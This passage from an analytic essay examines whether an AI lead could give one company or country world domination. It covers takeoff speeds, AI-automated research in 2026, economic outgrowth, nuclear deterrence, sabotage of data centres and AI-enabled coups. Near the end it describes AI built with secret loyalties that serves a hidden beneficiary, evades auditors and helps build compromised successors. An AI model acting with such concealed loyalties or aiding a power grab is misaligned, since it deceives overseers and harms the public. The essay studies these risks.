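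Hanson thought capability came mostly from a huge number of small innovations and pieces of knowledge. In his view, no single team could produce these faster than the rest of the world, and a team that refused to trade or share would fall behind. Farming and industry had each greatly sped up economic growth, and both had spread from where they began.

Events have so far supported Hanson on the number of competitors, since several companies have reached similar abilities by similar methods. They have given less support to his view that progress would come from combining many separate innovations. One general method, training a large network on enormous amounts of data, accounts for much of what modern AI can do, and a single company can apply it.

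In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted a takeoff that would be "slow" only by comparison, with the world economy doubling over four years before it first doubled over one. His main argument was that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, someone will build one that is slightly worse. The weaker AI would speed up research, so the world would already have changed a great deal when the stronger one arrived. The stronger AI's makers would then face rivals with AI almost as good as their own.

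Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's remark that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive advantage at 30 per cent or more.

Kokotajlo argued that a country 30 years ahead of the rest could have taken over the world during and after the Industrial Revolution. He thought that the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910, and that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If everything happened 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months might be enough. These comparisons are rough, and Kokotajlo admitted that he was no historian. For example, the German army of 1939 would have needed fuel, spare parts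 and ammunition that the world of 1910 could not supply, although he imagined the whole country going back in time with its factories.

Critics told Kokotajlo that a project could pull ahead only if it innovated faster than everyone else combined. He replied with a simple model in which each project can use all public innovations and its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets is then ahead of the others, even if it makes only a small share of the world's discoveries.

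He also expected a leading AI company to keep its secrets long enough to gain a decisive advantage. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. However, England was trying to seal off a whole economy for decades, while an AI company would need to protect only itself for a few years. Stolen secrets also take time to use. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, yet it made its first bomb four years after the United States did.

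Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in his argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 30 innovations that its rival lacks. If the rival gains ten innovations a year, it is three years behind. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the rival gains 100 a year, the same 30 innovations put it less than four months behind. The leader would need 300 innovations that its rival lacks to stay three years ahead.

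He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas came from public research, that would be like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance would still grow slightly, but the gap in seconds would shrink a lot.

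This matters for the toy example, which assumed that the rival always stayed three months behind. The gap, 2^(L/T), becomes large there because the doubling time T falls while the lead L stays the same. If most progress is public, L may fall too. A three-month lead with a 12-month doubling time gives a ratio of 1.19. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the lead shrinks to 0.3 months, the ratio is still 1.19.

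Faster progress would help the leader only if much of its progress came from its own secret work. Kokotajlo thought that one company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. This figure was a judgement that he did not derive from his model. Automation could bring a company closer to that share, since a developer whose AI systems were excellent researchers would depend less on ideas from universities and other companies.

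One reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested that secrecy might also become easier relative to the speed of research, because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which may not speed up as much as technology does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but he was unsure that it would be enough to offset leads becoming shorter in time. He concluded only that a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in past periods of rapid growth.

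Christiano's disagreement was narrower than Kokotajlo had thought. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He had doubts about smaller organisations such as companies, which would also have to deal with their governments.

The countries and companies that fell behind could pool their research. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than organising an embargo, because AI progress depended on rare, talented people talking face to face. His argument was reasonable in 2019, but it weakens as AI does more of the research, because a model, unlike a scientist, can be copied to each ally's data centres.

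Wu gives a different reason why several rivals could survive. They only need to stop the leader from dominating them, which usually takes less time than matching it. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until 1945. During such an interval, competitors can use the same published science to develop countermeasures. A leader may also get stuck on harder problems while others catch up, or be unaware of competitors working in secret.

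Wu writes about AI systems that compete with one another, but these points apply just as well to organisations that use AI. They establish Wu's conclusion that domination by one system is not inevitable, but they do not show that it is unlikely. AI could shorten the time between a discovery and a weapon, and small secret projects are a weak threat to the leader while the best AI needs huge data centres.

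### Automation and leads at the end of 2026

AI now does a substantial part of AI research. OpenAI estimated in November that its agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46 per cent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over this period, so part of the rise may be due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

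The agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' judgement. In interviews, the researchers credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

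Spending on agents has grown even faster than their success rate. The median OpenAI researcher used just over $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October. This fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But researchers can run many agents without getting much useful research out of them, so these figures are weak evidence about the speed of progress.

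METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides better evidence. METR found that, on clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's AI was improving at 1.9 times its historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, although it could not run a controlled experiment. Research with vaguer goals may have sped up less. In the toy example, a 1.9-fold increase in speed would cut a 12-month doubling time to 6.3 months and raise the value of a three-month lead from 1.19 to 1.39, far below 64.

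Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Kokotajlo had predicted in 2019 that leading companies would "go quiet" in this way early in a takeoff. The redactions suggest that Anthropic believes it knows things that would help its rivals, but they do not show that it is far ahead.

Kokotajlo is now one of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which sharply shortened its timelines because of METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Barring a deliberate slowdown, they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They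 give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

These forecasts deserve some caution. Fewer than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4 per cent under even the group's most aggressive model. Lifland and colleagues do not know exactly why the model was wrong, and much of their new forecast rests on one assessment of one company. Their methods also give median dates ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, March 2028, is near the end of this range.

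Leads in AI still look narrow. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP is not equal to VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem, which concerns how difficult algebraic calculations are, had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI might have had its proof for some time before Anthropic released its own, but by that day both companies clearly had AI that could solve the problem.

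The December cryptography results are more relevant to strategic advantage. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods. An organisation that alone knew of a serious weakness might be able to read its rivals' secrets until someone else found it. But in this case, two competitors had made similar discoveries before either announced one.

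A large gap could still open in the future, even though the two companies got their results at nearly the same time. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of a few weeks could mean a large difference in capability. Both companies are also American, so the small gap between them is little evidence of how far the United States is ahead of other countries.

China is the most important comparison. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and are some months behind the leading American models. The real gap is larger if American companies are holding back their strongest models and Chinese companies are not. But the American lead may matter less in a conflict, because theft can quickly erase a lead in software. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe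 and perhaps the model itself. The balance between the two countries would then depend much more on which had more chips.

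## From decisive advantage to control of the world

A decisive strategic advantage is by definition large enough for world domination, but no government could be sure in advance that its lead in AI was that large. It would have to want to dominate other states and be able to turn its lead into wealth or weapons that none of them could resist, though several have nuclear weapons.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

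A country might come to dominate without threatening anyone, if its economy grew so much faster than all the others that the others became insignificant by comparison. For example, a hypothetical country might produce 25 per cent of the world's output, about the American share today, and grow by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. After t years, its output would be (1/3) × (1.30/1.03)^t times that of everyone else combined. It would pass half of world output in the fifth year, 90 per cent after about 14 years and 99 per cent after about 25. The rest of the world would still double its output over the 25 years, but the country's own output would grow more than 600-fold.

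Davidson explains how such a difference in growth rates could arise in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative. In an ordinary economy, extra income does not quickly produce extra workers. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more of them, and they produce more output, which pays for more machines. Larger economies then grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson's equation for a country's output is

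Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose that there are only two economies, which neither trade with nor learn from each other. The larger one starts with 60 per cent of total output and grows at 6 per cent a year, so the smaller one grows at 4 per cent. Davidson's equation then gives these results:

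| Year | Growth rate of the larger economy | Its share of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 60% |
| 10 | 15% | 69% |
| 15 | 60% | 86% |
| 16 | 150% | 93% |
| 16.5 | 600% | 98% |

The larger economy makes about three-quarters of its gains after year 10, and by the end it is growing far faster than any country ever has. Davidson accepts that output would have to double every couple of years before one country could produce nearly everything. He thinks the best possible technology might let output double within weeks, but acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

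### Trade, copying and physical limits

Because countries trade, the size of a trading bloc matters more than the size of a country. If everyone had the technology for accelerating growth, the United States could not outgrow the rest of the world from a starting share of 25 per cent, because the other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster as a bloc with 75 per cent. The toy country avoids this problem only because no other country in the example has the new technology.

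A leader would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow everyone else by refusing to trade. Davidson thinks an early lead in AI might be enough to give it that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. (The figure makes sense if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3.) The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

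Refusing to trade would be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. If the United States lost access to ASML's chip-making machines, it would have to work out how to build them itself. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would recover in under two years. It could also use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms, or cut its ties gradually.

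Copying is a much bigger obstacle. The leader has to discover each new technology, while other countries can buy a robot and take it apart, or train their own AI on the outputs of the leader's AI. Japan and China caught up quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. If copying allowed the rest of the world to grow by 20 per cent a year instead of 3, the toy country would need 41 years to reach 90 per cent of world output. If the rest of the world grew by 25 per cent a year, it would need 84 years.

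The leader's own companies would spread the technology. Davidson gives the example of American AI that tells workers in German factories how to build advanced robots, which would leave the robots in Germany. American AI companies could earn a great deal by selling such services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. To stop the technology spreading, the American government would have to block these sales, making the country poorer in the short term. Davidson thinks it might block sales to authoritarian countries, as it already does with AI chips, but would find it hard to justify excluding other democracies.

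In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader argued that technology would leak much less once AI did all the research, because no human employee would know anything worth stealing. The commenter thought that even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. This is a better answer to the worry about spies than to the worry about sales, because a country that keeps its robots at home must also find all its factories, minerals and customers there.

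Physical limits would also slow the leader down. The United States uses energy at a rate of about 3 terawatts. If its economy grew 600-fold and its energy use grew in proportion, it would need roughly as much power as all the sunlight that falls on its territory. More efficient machines would reduce the total, as could a shift towards products that need little energy, such as software. But the economy would still need land and metals, and as these became scarce, their owners in other countries could charge more for them. The leader's share of world income might then stop rising long before it reached 99 per cent.

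Growth might continue in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have almost unlimited energy by present standards. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim much more than 60 per cent of the solar system. The others might see what was happening and object, but he finds it plausible that whoever moved first could take nearly everything. Even without a first-mover advantage, space could make a temporary lead permanent. The leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up technologically, but if it had taken 90 per cent of the available energy by then, it would stay ahead.

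A single company would find all this harder. Davidson supposes that an AI company with a monopoly on the best systems acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would overtake the rest of the world in nine months. He estimated that capital would double once a year just after AGI. At that rate, overtaking the rest of the world would take nearly nine years, which would give governments plenty of time to intervene. He later came to think faster doubling was more plausible, because the company's AI might be far beyond AGI by then.

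Even a country with most of the world's wealth might not be able to control the others. The interview summary *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* points out that the United States is 15 times richer than Russia but cannot force it to obey, because Russia can threaten nuclear retaliation.

### Overcoming nuclear retaliation

Believers in what Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine" expect AI to remove this protection. They think automated research will make the leader's advantage in AI insurmountable, and that the AI will then develop weapons that can disable an opponent cheaply and with little risk. These could include huge drone swarms, cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons, and missile defences good enough to make retaliation pointless. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" mostly agree about the technology, but supporters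 of the "replacement doctrine", who expect AI only to replace human labour, doubt that it will give anyone a weapon that defeats everyone else.

Nuclear deterrence depends on a "second-strike capability", the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with a devastating one. Winter-Levy and Lalwani described three general ways to undermine it on the 80,000 Hours podcast. An attacker could find and destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons before it launched them, cut the communications that carry its launch orders, or shoot down its missiles in flight.

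Each method would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose a country has 200 launchers, and an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The attacker would have only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all, and on average two would survive. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all 200, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.995 per cent for each. The failures would probably not be independent, so if the attacker had misunderstood how the submarines hide, many launchers might survive at once. The attacker also could not rehearse the attack against the real target.

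The argument that AI could nevertheless do this relies on speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage. Amadori and colleagues report that he expects this advantage to hold even against nuclear powers, partly because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, adds that military technology has so far advanced slowly enough for states to protect their arsenals against each new threat. A country that automated its military research might move decades ahead before its rivals could adapt.

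Delaney is more sceptical in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He notes that states can keep the computers that control their nuclear weapons disconnected from outside networks, so a cyberattack might never reach them. He also considers an attack by swarms of tiny drones that would block the missiles' launch mechanisms, but he expects that dozens of warheads could survive it and that their owner would probably launch them.

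Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that a disarming first strike is nearly impossible today because the attacker does not know where all the launchers and submarines are and lacks missiles fast and precise enough to destroy them. Both sides of the debate accept this. They disagree about how long it would remain true if one country had much better AI, and about whether the other country would use that time to build more launchers, hide them better or put its forces on higher alert. These countermeasures are mostly old technology, which a country behind in AI can already afford. They seem likely to keep deterrence working against a lead of a few months. Nobody has good evidence on whether they would work against a lead equivalent to decades of military research.

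The attacker's willingness to suffer losses also matters. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe a "balance of nerves", in which the side more willing to risk nuclear war over its vital interests tends to prevail, even if it is weaker. A government that could reduce the expected retaliation from 500 warheads to five would still risk losing several cities. Most governments would find that unacceptable, but one that expected to lose everything if its rival caught up might accept it.

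Conventional superiority also has limits. A chapter on the battlefield in Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* expresses doubt that an AI general could win decisive victories through genius alone, and similar caution about proposed "wonder-weapons". Even after winning, a state would have to govern the people it had defeated, or at least stop them from rearming. In the past this took large garrisons, which machines might eventually replace.

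### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

A state that fears domination can act before its rival is ready. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, argued that rival states would sabotage any project that looked likely to give its owner control of the world. They called this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. In their view, data centres are so easy to attack that this deterrence already exists. Their strategy also included keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and using AI to strengthen the economy and armed forces.

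A simple calculation shows when the threat would be credible. Suppose a state that has fallen behind expects the leader to dominate it with probability p if nobody interferes. Sabotage would prevent this with probability s but would start a major war with probability w. If the state thinks domination and war equally bad, sabotage makes sense when

s × p > w.

If p and s are both 50 per cent, the state should accept up to a 25 per cent risk of war. If the leader moves its computers underground and s falls to 10 per cent, the limit falls to 5 per cent.

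The state also needs to know that p is high. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider the arrangement stable only if countries can see much of each other's AI projects and easily disrupt them. Both conditions probably hold while training the best AI takes many thousands of advanced chips, but either could change. Projects would also need enough security to keep out terrorists and criminals, but not so much that foreign governments couldn't monitor and disrupt them. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour an international halt to dangerous AI development, rate the risk of war in this scenario as high.

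A rival's progress is harder to see in AI than in nuclear weapons, and this is one of the main differences between the two. A nuclear test shakes the ground and releases radioactive gas, but software can improve inside a data centre that looks the same from outside. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists this difficulty among the limits of the comparison with the Cold War. A country that can't tell how far a rival has got might wait until it is too late, or attack a project that is no threat.

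The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* objects instead that fear of nuclear war will not keep a state from racing if it considers losing its sovereignty worse. In the calculation above, a state that thinks domination twice as bad as war should accept a 50 per cent risk of war when p and s are both 50 per cent. This willingness to risk war makes threats of sabotage more credible, but the leader is also less likely to back down, because it may fear domination just as much.

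American analysts have begun to discuss such attacks openly. *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers what the United States should do if China is about to reach AGI first. The options include diplomacy, stealing the technology, cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the author, Jacob Stokes, thinks cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He recognises that missile strikes could lead to a general war.

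In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. This supports the claim that ordinary weapons can damage data centres, but neither host country has nuclear weapons. Attacking data centres in China or the United States would be far more dangerous. It might also only delay the target, since its researchers would keep their knowledge and could use chips elsewhere.

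Frelinger and Mueller offer an alternative in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), written for the research organisation RAND. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks, much as hardened missile silos and submarines protected nuclear forces in the Cold War. Rivals would then gain less by striking first. But the same resilience would protect a project that aimed at domination, so it would weaken the threat that MAIM relies on.

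### A lead that others can narrow

The country that reaches AGI first may not be the one that gains most from it. Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the history of military innovation suggests that being able to adopt a technology matters more than being first to it. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, which Mitre wrote with Joel Predd, therefore treats a sudden "wonder weapon" and a gradual shift in the military balance as separate problems. A sudden weapon would favour whoever had a lead of a few months, while a gradual shift would favour the country quickest to reorganise its armed forces and industry around AI. In *Superpowers and AGI*, Stokes similarly examines several ways Washington or Beijing could gain or lose influence as AGI develops, and does not expect dominance to follow automatically from being first.

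For now, the United States and China hold most of the power over AI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal calls the AI world "bipolar". In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing power in large clusters of AI chips, and China had 15 per cent. Countries such as India, Japan and the Gulf states hope to specialise in some part of the industry, or to benefit more from using AI than from inventing it. Segal doubts they could ever catch up if the best AI keeps needing enormous amounts of computing power and begins to improve itself.

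A five-to-one ratio in computing power is large, but China has nuclear weapons and far more manufacturing than its share of AI chips suggests. Factories, shipyards and drones would matter a great deal if AI had to turn its designs into weapons. Segal's figures are therefore better evidence that most countries could not become a singleton than that the United States could.

Segal also treats the leading AI companies as powers in their own right. American private investment in AI was over $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. A company that reached superintelligence first might have abilities its government lacked, and its country would then have the advantage only if it could control the company.

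### Why the holder of an advantage might hold back

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives several reasons why a human organisation with a decisive advantage might not use it to form a singleton. Its leaders might not want much more than they have, or might be unwilling to risk what they have to get more. They might follow moral or legal rules that forbid conquest whatever the benefits. They might disagree among themselves, or be unsure that their advantage was decisive. Bostrom contrasts such an organisation with a superintelligent machine that tries to maximise some quantity and has none of these inhibitions.

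A human-machine singleton falls between the two, because people set the aims and machines do the work. Leaders with limited ambitions would probably keep them under this arrangement, since having cheaper labour doesn't make a president who is content with one country want more. But limited ambition is less of a restraint when conquest is safe. Suppose a leader rates their present position at 90, control of the world at 100, and defeat at 0. For them, a takeover is worth attempting only if the chance of success is above 90 per cent. Before AI, nobody trying to conquer the world could have been that confident. A decisive advantage could raise the chance above 90 per cent, which would give even this leader a reason to try.

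Fear can have the same effect. If the leader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival will catch up and conquer their country, doing nothing is worth only 72 (0.8 × 90), and a takeover makes sense at any chance of success above 72 per cent. Risk aversion therefore protects the world only while doing nothing seems safe, and many people in government already think it isn't. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after the release of ChatGPT, American officials began to worry that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. They concluded that the United States had to stop China from getting it first.

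Rules against conquest could survive if leaders accept them, or if the AI follows them and its owners cannot remove them. Ordinary soldiers and officials have sometimes refused orders they found monstrous, and an AI could refuse more reliably if its developers trained it to. But a rule that only one developer enforces does little to stop a determined government, which can look for another supplier, as the Pentagon did after its dispute with Anthropic. Segal adds that the US military was using Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran even during the dispute.

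Internal disagreement is the restraint that AI would weaken most directly. Today, conquering other countries needs the cooperation of legislators, generals, factory workers and soldiers' families, and any of them can obstruct it. Davidson similarly argues that the United States is poorly organised to deliberately outgrow the rest of the world economically, because its companies compete with one another and its voters value prosperity and democracy. A small group that had seized power and used obedient AI to run the government could block trade much more easily. Where elections, courts and a free press still work, disagreement among citizens could remain a strong restraint, because they would still have votes even if AI replaced their labour.

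Uncertainty about whether the advantage is decisive would probably last longest. AI could model a war in great detail, but it would have to guess at secrets such as where submarines are and what orders their captains have. The leaders would also have to trust the AI's estimate without being able to test it.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years, until the first Soviet test in August 1949. This is the nearest historical case to a decisive advantage that its holder did not use. Americans at the time debated two ways to make the monopoly permanent, one peaceful and one violent.

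The peaceful one was the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect every country. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet government wanted the United States to destroy its weapons first, and it objected to the inspections and the loss of its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further without Soviet consent.

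If it had worked, the authority would have had one of the powers of a singleton, because it could have stopped any country from acquiring the most powerful weapon of the time. But it would have had no say over most other matters, and no army to overcome a large state that refused to comply.

The violent option was preventive war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of nuclear weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an attack. President Truman's government never adopted such a policy. In August 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace. The government disowned his remarks, and Truman told the nation the next week that the United States did not believe in preventive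 war.

Moral rules and democracy clearly had some influence on these decisions. American voters wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. During the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948 and 1949, the United States flew food and coal into the city instead of threatening to bomb Moscow.

It is much less clear that the United States was giving up a decisive advantage. It had about nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops might meanwhile have overrun western Europe. Given these figures, even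 a government with no moral objections could have decided against war.

The Americans also thought they had more time. Shortly before they learned of the Soviet test, their intelligence analysts still considered mid-1953 its most likely date. A leader who expects several more years of superiority has less reason to act at once, and may discover the mistake only after the opportunity has passed. AI companies and governments could make the same mistake about their rivals, or they could overestimate a rival's progress and act too early.

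The case therefore gives some support to each of Bostrom's reasons, but it does not show that any of them would restrain a state with a real chance of easy victory. In the late 1940s, conquest would have required millions of soldiers, a long occupation and the consent of a tired electorate. A state with robot soldiers and a reliable defence against retaliation would not face these obstacles in the same form, and its restraint would depend much more on its leaders' values and on whoever could still overrule them.

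A singleton could emerge without conquest. As Amadori and colleagues describe, Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is certain to win the AI race. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept limits on their own AI. The offer resembles the Baruch Plan, except that Stalin was able to reject that plan and build his own bomb. If the United States could detect and stop any attempt to build rival AI, nobody could challenge its power, even if other countries kept their own governments, laws and elections.

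## Who would hold the power: a company, a government or a few people

If one organisation came to dominate the world, much would depend on which people inside it gave the orders. Researchers mostly discuss four candidates: an AI company, an autocracy, the head of a democratic government, and a government working together with a company. Each lacks something it would need. For example, an AI company has no army, and a president who commands an army has to get the AI from someone else.

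### Why it matters who gives the orders

Power is already very unequal. The researcher Rose Hadshar points out in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that the three richest men in the world are worth around $1 trillion, and that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns as much as 1 per cent, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. Anyone with plans for the whole world therefore still has to bargain with many others who can refuse.

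Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* adapts a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, in which power is the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others resist. The rulers of a singleton would have this ability on nearly every question, so it would matter how many of them there were. A single ruler could approve a disastrous plan alone, whereas if a parliament of 500 were in charge, the plan would need 251 supporters and its opponents could try to reverse it later.

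Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate how many people should share such power. A larger group has more varied values, which probably improves its thinking and makes "moral trade" possible. For example, someone who cares most about ending animal suffering and someone who cares most about exploring space could both gain by supporting each other's projects. But varied values also make conflict and coordination failures more likely. The essay puts the best number between 10,000 and a million people, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. Members of a single political party would differ much less, so 10,000 of them would not meet that condition.

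The estimate is speculative, and it leaves out fairness and other reasons to oppose concentrated power. But a company board, a politburo and a president's office each have far fewer than 10,000 people, so the exact figure hardly matters.

### Rulers who need no followers

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that one could happen even in an established democracy. They start from the fact that all rulers, including dictators, have always needed other people as soldiers, officials and workers. This dependence spreads power through society, even against the ruler's wishes.

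Officials and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals caused a public outcry, and Nixon was out of office within a year. In August 1991, the heads of the Soviet army, police and security service put President Gorbachev under house arrest and sent tanks into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament building.

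Coup plotters also have to convince people that they will win. A colonel who joins a failed coup may go to prison, so many officers wait to see what the others do. Machines that followed orders would remove this problem. They would also make strikes and civil disobedience much less effective after a coup, because AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could replace the allies who had helped, whereas past dictators had to keep rewarding theirs.

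Davidson and colleagues consider AI that is better than top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and attacking computer networks. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of such a system. To get this range, they divide the company's likely computing power, about 10²³ operations per second, by estimates for the human brain of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The copies would work almost five times as many hours a year as the average American, so they would equal 5 million to 50 billion workers, compared with about 20 million full-time researchers worldwide.

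The low end of this range is a quarter of the world's research workforce and the high end is 2,500 times as large. The calculation also assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as the brain does. Still, it illustrates how a handful of executives could command more skilled labour than most governments employ.

### Loyalty and exclusive access

The report names three risk factors. One is AI with a "singular loyalty" to a leader, which follows that person's instructions even against the law or the interests of its institution. This could happen without any plot, because leaders have legitimate authority and training AI to obey them seems reasonable. The report gives the example of a military that hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis. Their makers trained them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has decided which comes first. This would matter only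 if the two conflicted, by which time the robots would already be in service.

Writing better rules is hard, because laws, orders and morality often conflict and an AI may not know enough to judge whether an order is legal. In a constitutional crisis, even courts and ministers may disagree about which orders are legal. A rule strict enough to rule out every coup might make the AI much less useful for ordinary work.

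AI could also have a secret loyalty, meaning that it would seem to serve its institution while advancing somebody else's interests. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely beneficiary is an executive of a leading AI company, although an official or a foreign government could also be behind it. They thought it would be very difficult to give the AI of early 2025 a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. But they expect this to become easier as AI takes over AI research, because fewer people will be watching and a compromised system could help to build its successors. Detection methods will also improve, but outside auditors would have a serious disadvantage if their own AI was much weaker than the AI they were inspecting.

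The remaining risk factor, exclusive access to very capable AI, could arise even if no government put AI in charge of weapons or ministries. Rising costs, an intelligence explosion or a state decision to centralise development could leave only one or two leading projects. Access could also narrow within these projects. Many employees can use the strongest models today because they need them for research. If AI did the research, a company could restrict the most dangerous capabilities to a few senior people for good safety reasons, giving them abilities that others could not match and might not even know about.

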